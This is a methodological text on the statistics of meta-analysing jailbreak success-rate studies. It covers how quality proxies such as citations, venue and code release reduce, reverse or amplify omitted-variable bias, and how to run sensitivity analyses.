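The closest evidence from AI safety comes from *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which compared 31 safety benchmarks released between November 2022 and November 2024 with 382 other papers on the same topics. Twelve of the benchmarks were about jailbreaks, 13 about hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) and six about prompt injection (instructions that an attacker adds to a model's input to mislead it). Public code was available for 87% of the benchmarks and 44% of the comparison papers.

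Two doctoral researchers separately tried to run each benchmark's example scripts, spending at most four hours setting up and fixing the code. The study used the better of their two results. Twelve of the 31 benchmarks (39%) ran as released, nine ran after changes, three did not run, and seven had no code to run. Four of the 12 jailbreak benchmarks ran as released. The most common faults were mismatched software versions and references to missing files.

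Chu and colleagues also scored the code with Pylint, a program that rates Python code out of ten, and other measures of complexity, maintainability and errors. They then compared these scores with signs of prestige, including the h-index, the largest number h for which an author has h papers with at least h citations each.

The highest h-index among a benchmark's authors had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the benchmark's citations per day, but no significant correlation with code quality. Pylint scores did not differ significantly by publication status (leading conference, other conference or unpublished) or by whether a benchmark had industry authors. The one exception was university ranking, as benchmarks from universities higher in a world ranking had more maintainable code, with a correlation of 0.57.

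Citations were also unrelated to the measures of code quality and maintenance. Benchmarks whose code ran had more citations per day than benchmarks with no accessible code. The study found no clear difference between benchmarks whose code ran and those whose code did not, so the advantage may come simply from having public code. In a separate survey of 42 safety researchers, 20 said better code made them more willing to cite a paper, while 14 said it made no difference.

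These results are evidence against treating citations or a famous author as a sign of careful work. They are weaker evidence about the accuracy of a study's results, because they concern code quality, which is different from judge accuracy. A tidy program can still score responses with a crude list of refusal phrases. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for the benchmarks' scientific quality, and that metascience researchers have no widely accepted way to measure it at scale.

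The study also covers too few benchmarks to detect moderate correlations reliably. Only 27 had public repositories, and with 27 data points a standard test would miss a true correlation of 0.4 almost half the time. The researchers' correction for multiple tests makes misses more likely. They calculated statistical power for their comparisons between benchmarks and other papers, but not for these correlations. They point out that the 31 benchmarks are every benchmark that met their criteria, not a sample. But a meta-analyst would want to apply the findings to papers on attacks and to work published after November 2024, which the correlations don't cover.

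Broken code can affect accuracy more directly. Six of the 27 repositories had problems with the software library for calling OpenAI's models. One tester fixed these by rewriting the calls, and the other by writing adapters or altering the library itself. Papers that use the same benchmark may therefore have run different code. It could be useful to record whether a paper's benchmark ran as released, even if the tidiness of the code is not worth recording.

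### Incomplete reports and poor methods

Completeness of reporting seems closer to quality than prestige does, but it doesn't always match quality. Soares, Daniels and colleagues (2004), in *Bad reporting does not mean bad methods for randomised trials*, checked 58 papers on 56 cancer trials against the trials' original protocols. All the trials came from one American research network, the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group.

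| Feature | Trials that had it | Papers that reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff could not foresee which treatment the next patient would get | 100% | 41% |
| The analysis kept all patients in their assigned groups | 83% | 69% |
| Researchers calculated the sample size in advance | 76% | 16% |
| Researchers clearly defined the outcomes in advance | 76% | 10% |

A reviewer who assumed that unreported precautions had not been taken would have marked down 59% of the papers on the first feature, all of them wrongly.

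However, the first row does not show how well reporting tracks conduct when conduct varies, because a feature that every trial has can't correlate with anything. The network's protocols went through several rounds of review before a trial began, and Soares and colleagues warn that its trials may not be typical. They also cite a study that compared papers on 63 breast cancer trials with information from the investigators and found the opposite, that faulty reports reflected faulty methods.

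Larger collections of trials suggest that missing information is somewhat useful as a warning. *Extension of the Composite Quality Score (CQS) as an appraisal tool* combines two studies covering 379 trials. Trials with inadequate or unclear concealment of treatment assignments showed effects 0.15 standard deviations larger than the rest, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.28. By the usual conversion, this is about 0.27 in log-odds. Because the analysis grouped inadequate and unclear trials together, it doesn't show how much of the difference came from trials that merely failed to report their method.

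These findings are compatible because missing details are a weak sign of poor quality among studies that all follow a strict protocol, and a stronger sign where methods vary. Jailbreak research has no equivalent of the cancer network's review of protocols, so complete reporting probably tracks quality there to some extent. The most promising item is whether a paper reports checking its judge against human labels, because such a check can lead directly to a more accurate judge. However, researchers may have done this check without reporting it.

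### Why economists include citations and impact factors

Economists routinely include measures of prestige in meta-regressions. Irsova and colleagues advise analysts to record when each study appeared, the impact factor of its outlet and its citations per year. The yearly rate matters because older papers have had more time to be cited.

Economists defend the practice partly by criticizing the many traditional reviews that cover only studies from leading journals. Such reviews assume that those journals publish reliable results. IZA World of Labor rejects this assumption, citing selective publication and failures to replicate important findings. Irsova and colleagues tell analysts not to exclude a study because of its outlet or suspected poor quality. An analyst can test whether results differ between outlets by including every study in the regression and using impact factor as a predictor.

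Their other argument concerns omitted-variable bias, which economists try to limit by including many features together, of which prestige is only one. Irsova and colleagues recommend recording 10 to 30 variables, mostly about data and methods. *Reporting guidelines for meta-analysis in economics* (Havránek, Stanley and colleagues, 2020) sets out a minimum list that includes the statistical method, the type of publication, and whether each study left out theoretically important variables. The list does not include citations or impact factor.

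The final estimate in such an analysis is the predicted result of a study that follows best practice. Economists define best practice mainly by a study's methods, and they include prestige to account for differences in quality that are not reflected in the recorded methods.

Other researchers object that the most cited papers and journals may be those that exaggerate most, a problem they call the "winner's curse". Irsova and colleagues report this objection but keep the citation measures, partly because some reviewers may demand them.

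The economists' case for using prestige as a proxy for quality is weaker for jailbreak papers. A published economic regression normally lists its control variables, so an analyst can record much of its quality directly. If jailbreak papers don't describe their judges, prestige has to substitute for information about the most important feature of the method. A dataset of 20 to 50 papers is also too small to estimate the effects of ten variables.

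### Testing a proxy on hand-coded studies

An analyst can test a proxy by measuring quality directly in some of the studies, for example by having people recheck a sample of each judge's decisions. The analyst should choose these studies at random and include enough of each type of attack. The people who measure quality should not know the value of the proxy, because knowing that a paper is famous could influence their scores.

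The scores used to test a proxy also need to measure a study's accuracy instead of its reporting. *Towards understanding the relation between citations and research quality in software engineering* compares citations with scores for rigour and relevance, which it describes as assessing "the quality in the reporting of research". A correlation with such scores would not show that a proxy tracks accuracy.

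Havránek and colleagues recommend that at least two people code the studies and publish how well they agree, though the second person may check only a substantial share of the studies. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, can be misleadingly low when nearly every study gets the same score. The two testers in Chu and colleagues' study agreed on almost all the installation guides, but kappa was only 0.467 because nearly all the guides were usable. Another measure, designed for such cases, gave 0.902.

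The next step is to calculate the correlation between the proxy and measured quality. To get a 95% confidence interval, the analyst converts the correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

then adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of hand-coded studies, and converts both ends back to correlations. The square of the correlation is the proxy's reliability, R, which largely determines how much bias the proxy can remove. The table shows the intervals for an observed correlation of 0.5, which gives an R of 0.25.

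| Hand-coded studies | Interval for the correlation | Interval for R |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.17 to 0.73 | 0.03 to 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 | 0.07 to 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.39 to 0.60 | 0.15 to 0.36 |

With 30 studies and a correlation of 0.5, the proxy could be nearly useless or could capture half of the variation in quality. Reporting only the correlation hides this uncertainty. The interval formula is approximate for rank correlations and for features that take only two values. Resampling the studies gives a better interval in those cases.

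Yes-or-no proxies are also limited in how closely they can match quality. Suppose 44% of papers release code, as in Chu and colleagues' comparison group, and 20% have a sound method. Even if every sound study released its code, the correlation between releasing code and having a sound method would be only 0.56, and R would be 0.32, because most papers with code would still be unsound.

Errors in the hand-coding make a proxy look worse than it is. If the coders' scores correlate at 0.8 with true quality, and their errors are unrelated to the proxy, a proxy that correlates at 0.5 with true quality will correlate at only 0.4 with the scores.

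To correct a comparison between types of attack, a proxy must account for the difference in quality between them, which a good overall correlation with quality doesn't guarantee. An analyst can check this by regressing measured quality on both the type of attack and the proxy. If the coefficient on the type of attack is near zero, studies with the same proxy value have similar quality whichever attack they test. The remaining bias is γ times this coefficient.

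The hand-coded studies can also reveal whether the proxy is linked to results other than through quality, or whether results affect the proxy. The analyst regresses the success rates on attack type, measured quality and the proxy together. If the proxy is connected to results only through quality, its coefficient should be close to zero. A clearly positive coefficient on citations would suggest that striking results attract citations. Errors in measured quality can also produce a nonzero coefficient, and a small sample may miss a real link, so this check can raise doubts about a proxy but can't prove it valid.

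### Combining several proxies

Combining proxies helps when each one tracks quality and they go wrong for different reasons. If k standardised proxies each have a correlation of r with quality and of c with one another, the correlation between their average and quality is

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c))

If three proxies each have a correlation of 0.4 with quality, R is 0.16 for any one of them. If they have nothing in common except quality, their correlation with one another is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Their average then has a correlation of 0.60 with quality, and R rises to 0.36. If their correlation with one another is instead 0.6, their average has a correlation of only 0.47 with quality, and R is 0.22.

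Citations, venue and the top author's h-index probably make a weak combination, because all three partly measure prestige. A more useful combination might be whether the authors report checking their judge, whether the code runs as released, and the authors' record before the study. If a study's result affects one of the proxies, including that proxy would bias the combined score, however well the others work.

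An analyst can instead enter the proxies separately, which shows how each relates to the results. However, this uses more moderators, when the data can support only a few, and overlapping proxies can give nonsensical coefficients. Chu and colleagues tried to predict the citations of their 31 benchmarks from eight features. The top author's h-index had a large positive coefficient, but the top author's citation count had a large negative one. They attribute the negative coefficient to the small sample and overlap between the features, and do not rely on it.

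Scherer and Emslander (2023) explain in *Utilizing Primary Study Quality in Meta-Analyses* that adding up a checklist treats its items as equally important measures of one underlying thing. They advise checking the correlations between items first. If these are all positive and at least moderate, a factor model can estimate what the items have in common and weight them accordingly. If the items measure prestige, however, the common factor would be prestige, so an analyst still has to compare the score with measured quality.

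Scherer and Emslander also describe choosing quality indicators by how well they predict the studies' results. This is risky for jailbreak papers, because a proxy caused by the results would predict them well even if it measured quality poorly. Bayesian model averaging, which Irsova and colleagues recommend for choosing among many variables, has the same weakness because it runs many regressions with different sets of variables and gives more weight to those that fit the results better. Analysts should choose proxies and their weights using the hand-coded measurements of quality, or decide on them before looking at the success rates.

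The choice of score can change the conclusion. *Primary Study Quality in Psychological Meta-Analyses* (Hohn, Slaney and Tafreshi, 2019) describes earlier research in which 25 published quality scales, applied to the same studies, gave widely different pooled effects. Analysts should therefore report results for each plausible proxy as well as for the combined score.

Analysts should include whichever quality score they choose as a predictor in the regression. Scherer and Emslander advise against weighting studies by quality, because the weights introduce bias of their own. They also advise against excluding low-scoring studies, which narrows the evidence and makes it easier to drop inconvenient results. They suggest testing whether the between-study variance changes with quality. For jailbreaks, this test could detect judges that give scores that are too high in some papers and too low in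 others, which a proxy's coefficient would miss.

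## Calculating the bias that remains after a proxy is added

Even a proxy that meets all four conditions removes only part of the bias, because studies with the same proxy value can still differ in quality. According to *A proxy-based approach for unmeasured confounding in electronic health records research* (2025), the remaining bias depends on how strongly the unmeasured variable affects the outcome and how unevenly it is distributed between groups with the same proxy value. For jailbreak papers, the first is γ and the second is the difference in quality between papers that study different attacks but have the same proxy value.

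### A proxy that equals quality plus noise

Suppose x, q and p each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let r now be the correlation between the moderator and quality. The regression without q estimates β1 + γr, so the original bias is γr.

In the simplest case, the proxy is quality plus random noise, and the noise is unrelated to the moderator and the results. R is the square of the correlation between the proxy and quality, so that correlation is √R. The proxy is related to the moderator only through quality, so its correlation with the moderator is r√R.

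To see what the regression does with the proxy, write quality as the best straight-line prediction from x and p, plus a remainder that is unrelated to both:

q = bx + cp + remainder

Substituting this into the model adds γb to the coefficient on x, so γb is the residual bias. Correlating both sides of the equation with x, and then with p, gives

r = b + c × r√R

√R = b × r√R + c

The second line gives c = √R(1 − br). Putting this into the first line gives r = b + rR(1 − br), and therefore

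residual bias = γb = γ × r(1 − R)/(1 − r²R)

Dividing by the original bias, γr, gives the share that remains:

(1 − R)/(1 − r²R)

*The Mechanics of Omitted Variable Bias* (Steiner and Kim, 2016) derives a longer formula for two omitted variables, which reduces to this one when the second has no effect. In a weighted meta-regression, the correlations should use the same weights as the regression.

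| Correlation of proxy with quality | Bias left if r = 0.1 | Bias left if r = 0.5 | Bias left if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (R = 0.25) | 75% | 80% | 89% |
| 0.71 (R = 0.5) | 50% | 57% | 74% |
| 0.9 (R = 0.81) | 19% | 24% | 39% |

When r is 0.5, a proxy needs a correlation of 0.76 with quality to halve the bias, and 0.96 to remove 90% of it. The three independent proxies combined earlier, which had an R of 0.36, would leave 70% of the bias.

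The share of bias left also grows with r, so the same proxy can remove most of the bias in one dataset and almost none in another. In *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding*, Dalal, Horng and colleagues (2026) simulated two studies with equally reliable proxies (R = 0.8). The regressions gave similar estimates (3.48 and 3.32) with similar standard errors (0.054 and 0.050), but the true effects were 2.4 and 3.0, so the estimates were too high by about 1.1 and 0.3. In the first study, the unmeasured variable almost completely determined the exposure, so r was close to 1. The formula shows that nearly 100% of the bias remains in that study and 26% in the other.

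Dalal and colleagues also show that an analyst can calculate one factor in the residual bias. In their version of the formula, the bias is the product of γ, the variance of the proxy's noise, and a ratio obtained by regressing the moderator on the proxy. The ratio is the proxy's coefficient divided by the variance of the moderator that the proxy leaves unexplained. If γ and the noise are the same in two sets of papers, the set with the larger ratio has more bias left.

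### An example with loose judges

Suppose there are 100 studies of automated attacks and 100 of hand-written ones. Automated attacks truly raise the log-odds of success by 0.5. Some studies use a loose judge, which adds 1.5 to the log-odds, and the rest use a strict one. (Real judges rarely shift every result by the same amount.) Loose judges score 80% of the studies of automated attacks and 30% of the studies of hand-written ones. Without any adjustment, the estimated difference is

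0.5 + 1.5 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 1.25

so the bias is 0.75.

The analyst doesn't know which judge each study used, but does know which studies appeared at leading venues. If venue is a weak proxy for the judge, leading venues might have published 60% of the strict-judge studies and 40% of the loose-judge ones. If it is a strong proxy, they might have published 90% and 10%, respectively.

| Proxy | Venue | Automated: loose judges | Hand-written: loose judges | Gap |
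|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Leading | 32 of 44 (72.7%) | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 50.5 points |
| Weak | Other | 48 of 56 (85.7%) | 18 of 46 (39.1%) | 46.6 points |
| Strong | Leading | 8 of 26 (30.8%) | 3 of 66 (4.5%) | 26.2 points |
| Strong | Other | 72 of 74 (97.3%) | 27 of 34 (79.4%) | 17.9 points |

A regression on attack type and venue compares the two types within each kind of venue and averages the results. If the studies have equal weights, each comparison counts in proportion to n1n2/(n1 + n2), where n1 and n2 are the numbers of studies of the two types. For the weak proxy, these weights are 24.2 and 25.3, and the average gap is 48.5 points. For the strong proxy they are 18.7 and 23.3, and the average gap is 21.6 points. The estimates are therefore

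weak proxy: 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.485 = 1.23

strong proxy: 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.216 = 0.82

The weak proxy removes 3% of the bias. The strong proxy classifies nine in ten studies correctly, but it only reduces the bias from 0.75 to 0.32, which is 43% of the original.

The formula gives the same answers. The correlation between attack type and judge is 0.50, and the correlation between the strong proxy and judge is 0.80 in absolute value, so R is 0.64. The share of the bias that remains is therefore 0.36/(1 − 0.25 × 0.64), or 43%. The formula works for yes-or-no variables as long as the proxy is unrelated to attack type among studies with the same kind of judge.

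### Predicting the result of an ideal study

To estimate the average success rate, rather than a difference between attacks, an analyst may set the proxy to its best value and use the regression's prediction. This usually corrects too little, because noise in the proxy flattens its slope. Dalal and colleagues give the standard result that, in a regression with only one predictor, the slope shrinks in proportion to R.

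With a moderator in the regression as well, the slope on a proxy measured in the same units as quality is

γ × R(1 − r²)/(1 − r²R)

The fraction multiplying γ equals the share of the bias that the proxy removes from the comparison between attacks. This share is 20% when r and the proxy's correlation with quality are both 0.5. If an ideal study is two units better than the average one, the correct adjustment is 2γ, but setting the proxy two units above its average gives only 0.4γ.

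In the loose-judge example, suppose strict judges would give an average success rate of 30% across the two types, averaged on the log-odds scale. The unadjusted average is 49%. The predicted rate for a study at a leading venue is 47% with the weak proxy and 35% with the strong one. Both predictions are too high because some studies at leading venues also use loose judges.

### When the proxy has other links to the moderator

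The noise assumption fails if the moderator and the proxy are related for reasons other than quality, as when automated attacks come with code whether or not the study is careful. The two equations for b still hold, but the correlation between moderator and proxy is no longer r√R. Solving them with all three correlations left free gives

residual bias = γ(r_xq − r_pq × r_xp)/(1 − r_xp²)

where r_xq is the correlation between moderator and quality, r_pq between proxy and quality, and r_xp between moderator and proxy.

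The bias can change sign. Suppose studies of automated attacks are slightly better than the rest (r_xq = 0.2), code release is modestly related to quality (r_pq = 0.3), and automated attacks nearly always come with code (r_xp = 0.8). The original bias is 0.2γ. Adding code release changes it to

γ(0.2 − 0.3 × 0.8)/(1 − 0.8²) = −0.11γ

The regression now overstates the quality of automated studies, because it counts their code as evidence of care. The remaining bias is smaller than the original but has the opposite sign, so an analyst who assumed that the proxy had removed only part of the original bias would get its direction wrong.

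The bias can also grow. Let the first two correlations both be 0.1 and the third be −0.7, as might happen if the proxy were the involvement of professional testers, who mostly write attacks by hand. The residual bias is

γ(0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7)/(1 − 0.7²) = 0.33γ

which is more than three times the original 0.1γ. The proxy makes the hand-written studies look better than they are, which raises the numerator from 0.1 to 0.17. The denominator then roughly doubles the result.

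Adding a proxy can even create bias where there was none. If quality is the same for both types of attack, r_xq is zero and the unadjusted comparison is correct. With an r_pq of 0.4 and an r_xp of 0.5, adding the proxy introduces a bias of −0.27γ. Here, attack type and quality both influence the proxy, which makes it a collider. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016) explain in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* that holding a collider constant produces a spurious association between the variables that influence it, or between others related to them. Among papers with code, for example, those with hand-written attacks are more likely to come from careful teams, because hand-written attacks don't themselves require code.

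Adding the proxy reduces the size of the bias only if r_pq × r_xp lies between r_xq × r_xp² and r_xq × (2 − r_xp²). Below this range, the proxy increases the original bias. Above it, the proxy overcorrects, leaving a larger bias in the opposite direction. When r_xq and r_xp are both positive, the lower limit means that higher proxy values must still go with higher quality among studies of the same type of attack.

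### Why a useless proxy can do harm

A proxy unrelated to quality leaves the bias unchanged if it is also unrelated to the moderator. If it is related to the moderator, the general formula gives a bias of γr_xq/(1 − r_xp²), which is always larger than the original. Pearl (2012) derives the factor 1/(1 − r_xp²) in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates*. When r_xp is 0.8, this factor multiplies the bias by 2.8.

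Teams choose automated attacks for several reasons, some of which are unrelated to how well they measure success. Suppose one such reason is that their funder prefers projects that produce software. In an unadjusted comparison, this preference adds variation in attack type that weakens the link between attack type and quality. Holding the funder constant removes that variation, so quality accounts for a larger share of the variation that remains.

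The same thing can happen with a variable that does belong in the regression. *Causal Simulation Experiments* (2020) describes a simulation in which adding a confounder made the bias about 65% larger. The confounder was strongly related to the treatment but only weakly to the outcome. Pearl advises ranking candidate variables by their importance to the outcome instead of by how well they predict the treatment. For jailbreak papers, this advice is safe only for features fixed before the experiment.

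Adding a proxy can also increase the total bias if it removes one of two biases that partly cancel. Suppose the true advantage of automated attacks is 0.5, loose judges raise the estimate by 0.75, and the newer, better-defended models in the papers on automated attacks lower it by 0.6. The unadjusted estimate is then 0.65. Suppose also that publication year fully captures the difference between models, is unrelated to the judges, and has a correlation of 0.5 with attack type. Adding year removes the −0.6 and multiplies the 0.75 by 1/(1 − 0.25), so the bias becomes 1.0 and the estimate 1.5. Steiner and Kim show that when two such biases have opposite signs, adjusting for one always increases the size of the total bias if the other is at least half as large as the one removed.

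These formulas are for linear regression. *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding* (Ding, VanderWeele and Robins, 2017) extends the amplification result to other models under assumptions about the directions of the effects. Pearl shows that amplification is less universal outside linear models, where adjusting for such a variable sometimes reduces bias and sometimes introduces it. A regression on log-odds that assumes fixed shifts is linear, but the true relationship is more complicated if the judge's errors depend on the attack.

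### When the result influences the proxy

If high success rates attract citations, citations are related to the part of the result that neither attack type nor quality explains, which is u + e in the model. Let k be the covariance between the standardised proxy and u + e. The bias becomes

[γ(r_xq − r_pq × r_xp) − k × r_xp]/(1 − r_xp²)

The new term is zero if the result does not influence the proxy (k = 0) or if the moderator and proxy are uncorrelated. Pearl's formula for adjusting for a variable that both treatment and outcome affect has the same form.

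For example, suppose u + e has a variance of 1.5 (standard deviation 1.22) and a correlation of 0.4 with citations, so k is 0.49. Suppose also that papers on automated attacks tend to have more citations, with an r_xp of 0.3. The new term is then −0.49 × 0.3/0.91 = −0.16 for each standard deviation of the moderator. Two groups with equal numbers of papers are two standard deviations apart on the moderator, so the estimated difference between them falls by 0.32. If quality caused no bias, a true difference of 0.5 would appear as 0.18. A fall in the estimate after adding citations therefore does not prove that the regression removed bias.

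### Three false reassurances

When a variable is added to the meta-regression, the fall in the between-study variance, τ², measures how much scatter the variable explains, whatever the source of the scatter. The bias may not fall at all. In the loose-judge example, suppose true results vary with a variance of 0.6 within each type of attack and differences between judges add 0.42, for a τ² of 1.02. Adding the strong venue proxy lowers τ² to 0.78, a fall of 23%. Now suppose the size of the target model explains half of the true variation and is unrelated to attack type and judge. Adding model size instead would lower τ² by about 30%, more than the strong proxy does, but leave the whole bias of 0.75 in place.

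A statistically significant coefficient on the proxy is also weak evidence that the proxy has removed the bias, because it only shows that the proxy is related to the results. If sampling error adds a variance of 0.1, about 30 papers are enough to detect the strong proxy's coefficient 80% of the time, although that proxy leaves 43% of the bias. Detecting the weak proxy's coefficient equally often takes about 700 papers, and that proxy leaves 97% of the bias.

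Researchers often make a related mistake about the moderator. If attack type remains significant after they add venue, they may conclude that it matters at equal study quality, when they have only shown that it matters at equal venue. Supply Side Liberal's *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs is Harder than You Think* (2019) quotes Jacob Westfall and Tal Yarkoni, who warn against extending conclusions about observed measures to the underlying concepts and describe the practice as nearly universal.

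Adding studies narrows the interval but does not move its centre towards the true difference. With the strong proxy and the same variances, 40 papers would typically give an interval from about 0.2 to 1.5, which contains the true difference of 0.5. With 400 papers, the interval would typically be about 0.6 to 1.0, which excludes the true difference. Bruns and Ioannidis make the same point in *Publication and Data-Mining Bias in Observational Research* about economic regressions that omit a relevant variable.

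### When adding a proxy is guaranteed to help

McCallum (1972) and Wickens (1972), in *A Note on the Use of Proxy Variables*, found that a poor proxy is better than none if the aim is to minimise bias in the other coefficients. Carson (1983), in *On the Use of Ordinal and Dummy Explanatory Variables*, notes that this result depends on restrictions on how the variables are correlated. Frost (1979) also examined this bias in *Proxy variables and specification bias*.

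If a proxy equals quality plus unrelated noise, adding it never enlarges or reverses the bias, however weak the proxy is. In the residual-bias formula, the share of the bias that remains is (1 − R)/(1 − r²R), which always lies between 0 and 1.

Analysts can partly test the noise assumption. It implies that r_xp equals r_xq × r_pq, so the proxy can't be more strongly correlated with the moderator than with quality. If code release correlates at 0.8 with attack type, and nobody believes it correlates that strongly with quality, the assumption is false. The earlier examples of reversed and enlarged bias would both fail this test. Passing it doesn't prove the assumption, because a smaller r_xp can also come from links unrelated to quality.

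*On the Robustness of Coefficient Estimates to the Inclusion of Proxy Variables* (Bollinger and Minier, 2015) shows that including every available proxy for one unobserved variable minimises the bias in the other coefficients. The result holds even if the proxies' errors are correlated with one another, but it assumes that they are uncorrelated with the other predictors and with the unexplained part of the outcome.

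Their result also weakens a common robustness check, in which an analyst swaps one proxy for another and reports that the conclusion holds. Under their assumptions, every such regression is biased in the same direction, and using fewer proxies never reduces the bias. Agreement between the estimates is therefore not evidence that the bias is small. If adjusting for venue gives an estimate of 1.23, adjusting for author record gives 1.15 and adjusting for both gives 1.10, the true difference is lower than all three.

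Bias remains even with a more flexible regression. *Measurement Error and Nonlinear Confounding* (2026) derives the bias left after subtracting from the treatment and the outcome their exact averages at each value of the proxies, which is the best that machine learning could achieve. This bias depends on the part of the unobserved variable that the proxies can't predict, and fitting a different curve doesn't supply that information.

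Reducing bias doesn't always make an estimate more accurate. Aigner (1974), in *MSE dominance of least squares with errors-of-observation*, accounted for variance as well as bias and found that including the proxy is usually better, but not always. Under the noise assumption, with r and the proxy's correlation with quality both at 0.5, adding the proxy cuts the squared bias by 36% and raises the variance of the moderator's coefficient by at most 7%. This improves accuracy whenever the original bias exceeds about 0.43 standard errors. With 20 papers, the data can support only a few moderators, and using the proxy as one of them may be a bigger drawback than the added variance.

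The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible datasets. In a single dataset, the proxy's noise may be correlated with the moderator by chance. Carson simulated regressions with 100 observations, in which the predictor of interest was correlated at only 0.088 with an unavailable variable. Leaving that variable out gave an average error of 0.12 in a coefficient of 2. The average error was −0.17 with a proxy that sorted the variable into two categories and 0.01 with a proxy that used four. A chance correlation probably explains why the two-category proxy did worse than no proxy.

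Epidemiologists have a similar guarantee for yes-or-no variables. It concerns misclassification of a confounder, where a variable related to both treatment and outcome is sometimes recorded incorrectly. Greenland argued in 1980 that adjusting for the recorded value gives an estimate between the unadjusted one and the truth, and others cited this for three decades without a proof. *On the Nondifferential Misclassification of a Binary Confounder* (Ogburn and VanderWeele, 2011) proves it for cases where the chance of misclassification does not depend on the treatment or the outcome, and the confounder affects the outcome in the same direction in both treatment groups.

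They also constructed a case in which the second condition fails. The true risk ratio was 1.246 and the unadjusted estimate was 1.244. Adjusting for the proxy, the misclassified variable, increased the bias by moving the estimate to 1.203.

Jailbreak judges can also violate the second condition. In the experiment by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, the trained classifier recorded far more successes than the language-model judge for translation attacks (62.7% against 2.7%) and far fewer for persuasion attacks (6.7% against 52.7%). If papers comparing these two attacks used a mix of the two judges, a proxy for the type of judge would not be guaranteed to reduce the bias.

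Peña (2020), *On the Monotonicity of a Nondifferentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder*, shows that the guarantee holds under a version of this condition that analysts can check in the observed data. They would check whether papers at leading venues report lower success rates for each of the two types of attack. With only about ten papers of each type, chance could easily hide or reverse the pattern.

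If quality has more than two levels, adjusting for a proxy is guaranteed to reduce bias only under stronger assumptions. Ogburn and VanderWeele cite work by Brenner showing that adjusting for a misclassified variable with several categories can increase the bias or reverse it. Their later paper, *Bias attenuation results for nondifferentially mismeasured ordinal and coarsened confounders* (2013), restores the guarantee for ordered categories if the confounder's effects on treatment and outcome each run consistently in one direction. For judges, this would mean that each step from strict to loose raises both the reported success rate and the share of papers that study the same type of attack.

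Even when these conditions hold, they show only that adding the proxy reduces the bias, not by how much. *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (2016) describes a method by Greenland and Lash that can remove the bias completely. It requires outside information on how often the proxy takes each value at each level of the true variable. When venue is the proxy for judge strictness, this information is the proportion of strict-judge studies, and of loose-judge studies, that leading venues publish. The coding sheet can't provide these proportions when papers don't describe their judges.

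## Bounding the remaining bias without new measurements

When papers do not describe their judges, an analyst cannot calculate the remaining bias directly, but can run a sensitivity analysis by trying a range of values for the unknown quantities behind the bias and judging which are plausible. The values at which the conclusion would change are called tipping points.

### A table of possible biases

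In the loose-judge example, the regression with the weak venue proxy estimated that automated attacks raise the log-odds of success by 1.23. The corrected estimate is

1.23 − shift × gap

The shift is how much a loose judge adds to the log-odds. The gap is how much the share of studies with loose judges differs between the two types of attack, among studies at the same kind of venue.

| Shift | Gap of 10 points | Gap of 30 points | Gap of 50 points | Gap of 70 points |
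|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.18 | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 1.0 | 1.13 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 1.5 | 1.08 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 2.5 | 0.98 | 0.48 | −0.02 | −0.52 |
| 3.5 | 0.88 | 0.18 | −0.52 | −1.22 |

In the example, the true shift is 1.5 and the true gap is 48.5 points, which give the right answer of 0.5, but the analyst would not know these values. For the whole estimate to be bias, a loose judge would have to add about 2.5 with that gap, or 4.1 with a gap of 30 points. A shift below 1.23 could not produce the whole estimate even if every study of automated attacks used a loose judge and no other study did.

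Thresholds other than an estimate of zero are also worth testing. With the variances assumed earlier and 200 studies, the 95% confidence interval around 1.23 runs from about 0.9 to 1.5, and a shift of only 1.9 would bring its lower end to zero. If differences below 0.25 have no practical importance, a shift of 2.0 would bring the estimate down to that threshold.

### Judging whether a tipping point is plausible

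A tipping point in log-odds is easier to interpret as an error rate for the judge. A shift of 2.5 turns a true success rate of 30% into a measured rate of 84%. To produce that shift, a judge that recognised every real success would also have to pass 77% of the failures. For a shift of 1.5, it would have to pass 51%.

The analyst can then look for judges that differ by this much. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, keyword matching gave results 2.2 higher on average than the language-model judge, and more than 2.5 higher for three of the eight attacks. If the loose judges in the dataset are probably lists of refusal phrases, a shift of 2.5 is plausible, and the regression does not establish that automated attacks work better. Other judges differ much less. The two that scored the same runs of an AI agent in the DeepSeek Harness assessment reported 7.6% and 12.6%, which are about 0.6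 apart. If the analyst has good reason to think the judges in the dataset differ no more than that, bias cannot explain the whole estimate.

Papers that name their judges give a rough idea of the gap. It may be larger among papers that don't, because authors with poor judges may be less willing to describe them, so the table should include larger gaps than the first group shows. The analyst should choose the plausible ranges before fitting the regression, because it is tempting to call a value implausible after learning that it would overturn the result.

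### Comparing the judge with recorded features

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, offer a version of this analysis that does not depend on the units of the hidden variable. They describe omitted-variable bias as the variable's "impact times its imbalance", which are the shift and the gap, and restate both as shares of variation. Let s_y be the share of the remaining variation in results that the hidden variable would explain, after accounting for attack type and the recorded features. Let s_x be the share of the remaining variation in attack type that it would explain. Then

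size of bias = SE × √(df × s_y × s_x / (1 − s_x))

where SE is the standard error of the moderator's coefficient and df is the regression's degrees of freedom (the number of studies minus the number of coefficients).

They also propose a single summary, the robustness value. If a hidden variable explains less than this share of both the results and the moderator, it cannot reduce the coefficient to zero. With f equal to the coefficient's t-value divided by √df, the robustness value is

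½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

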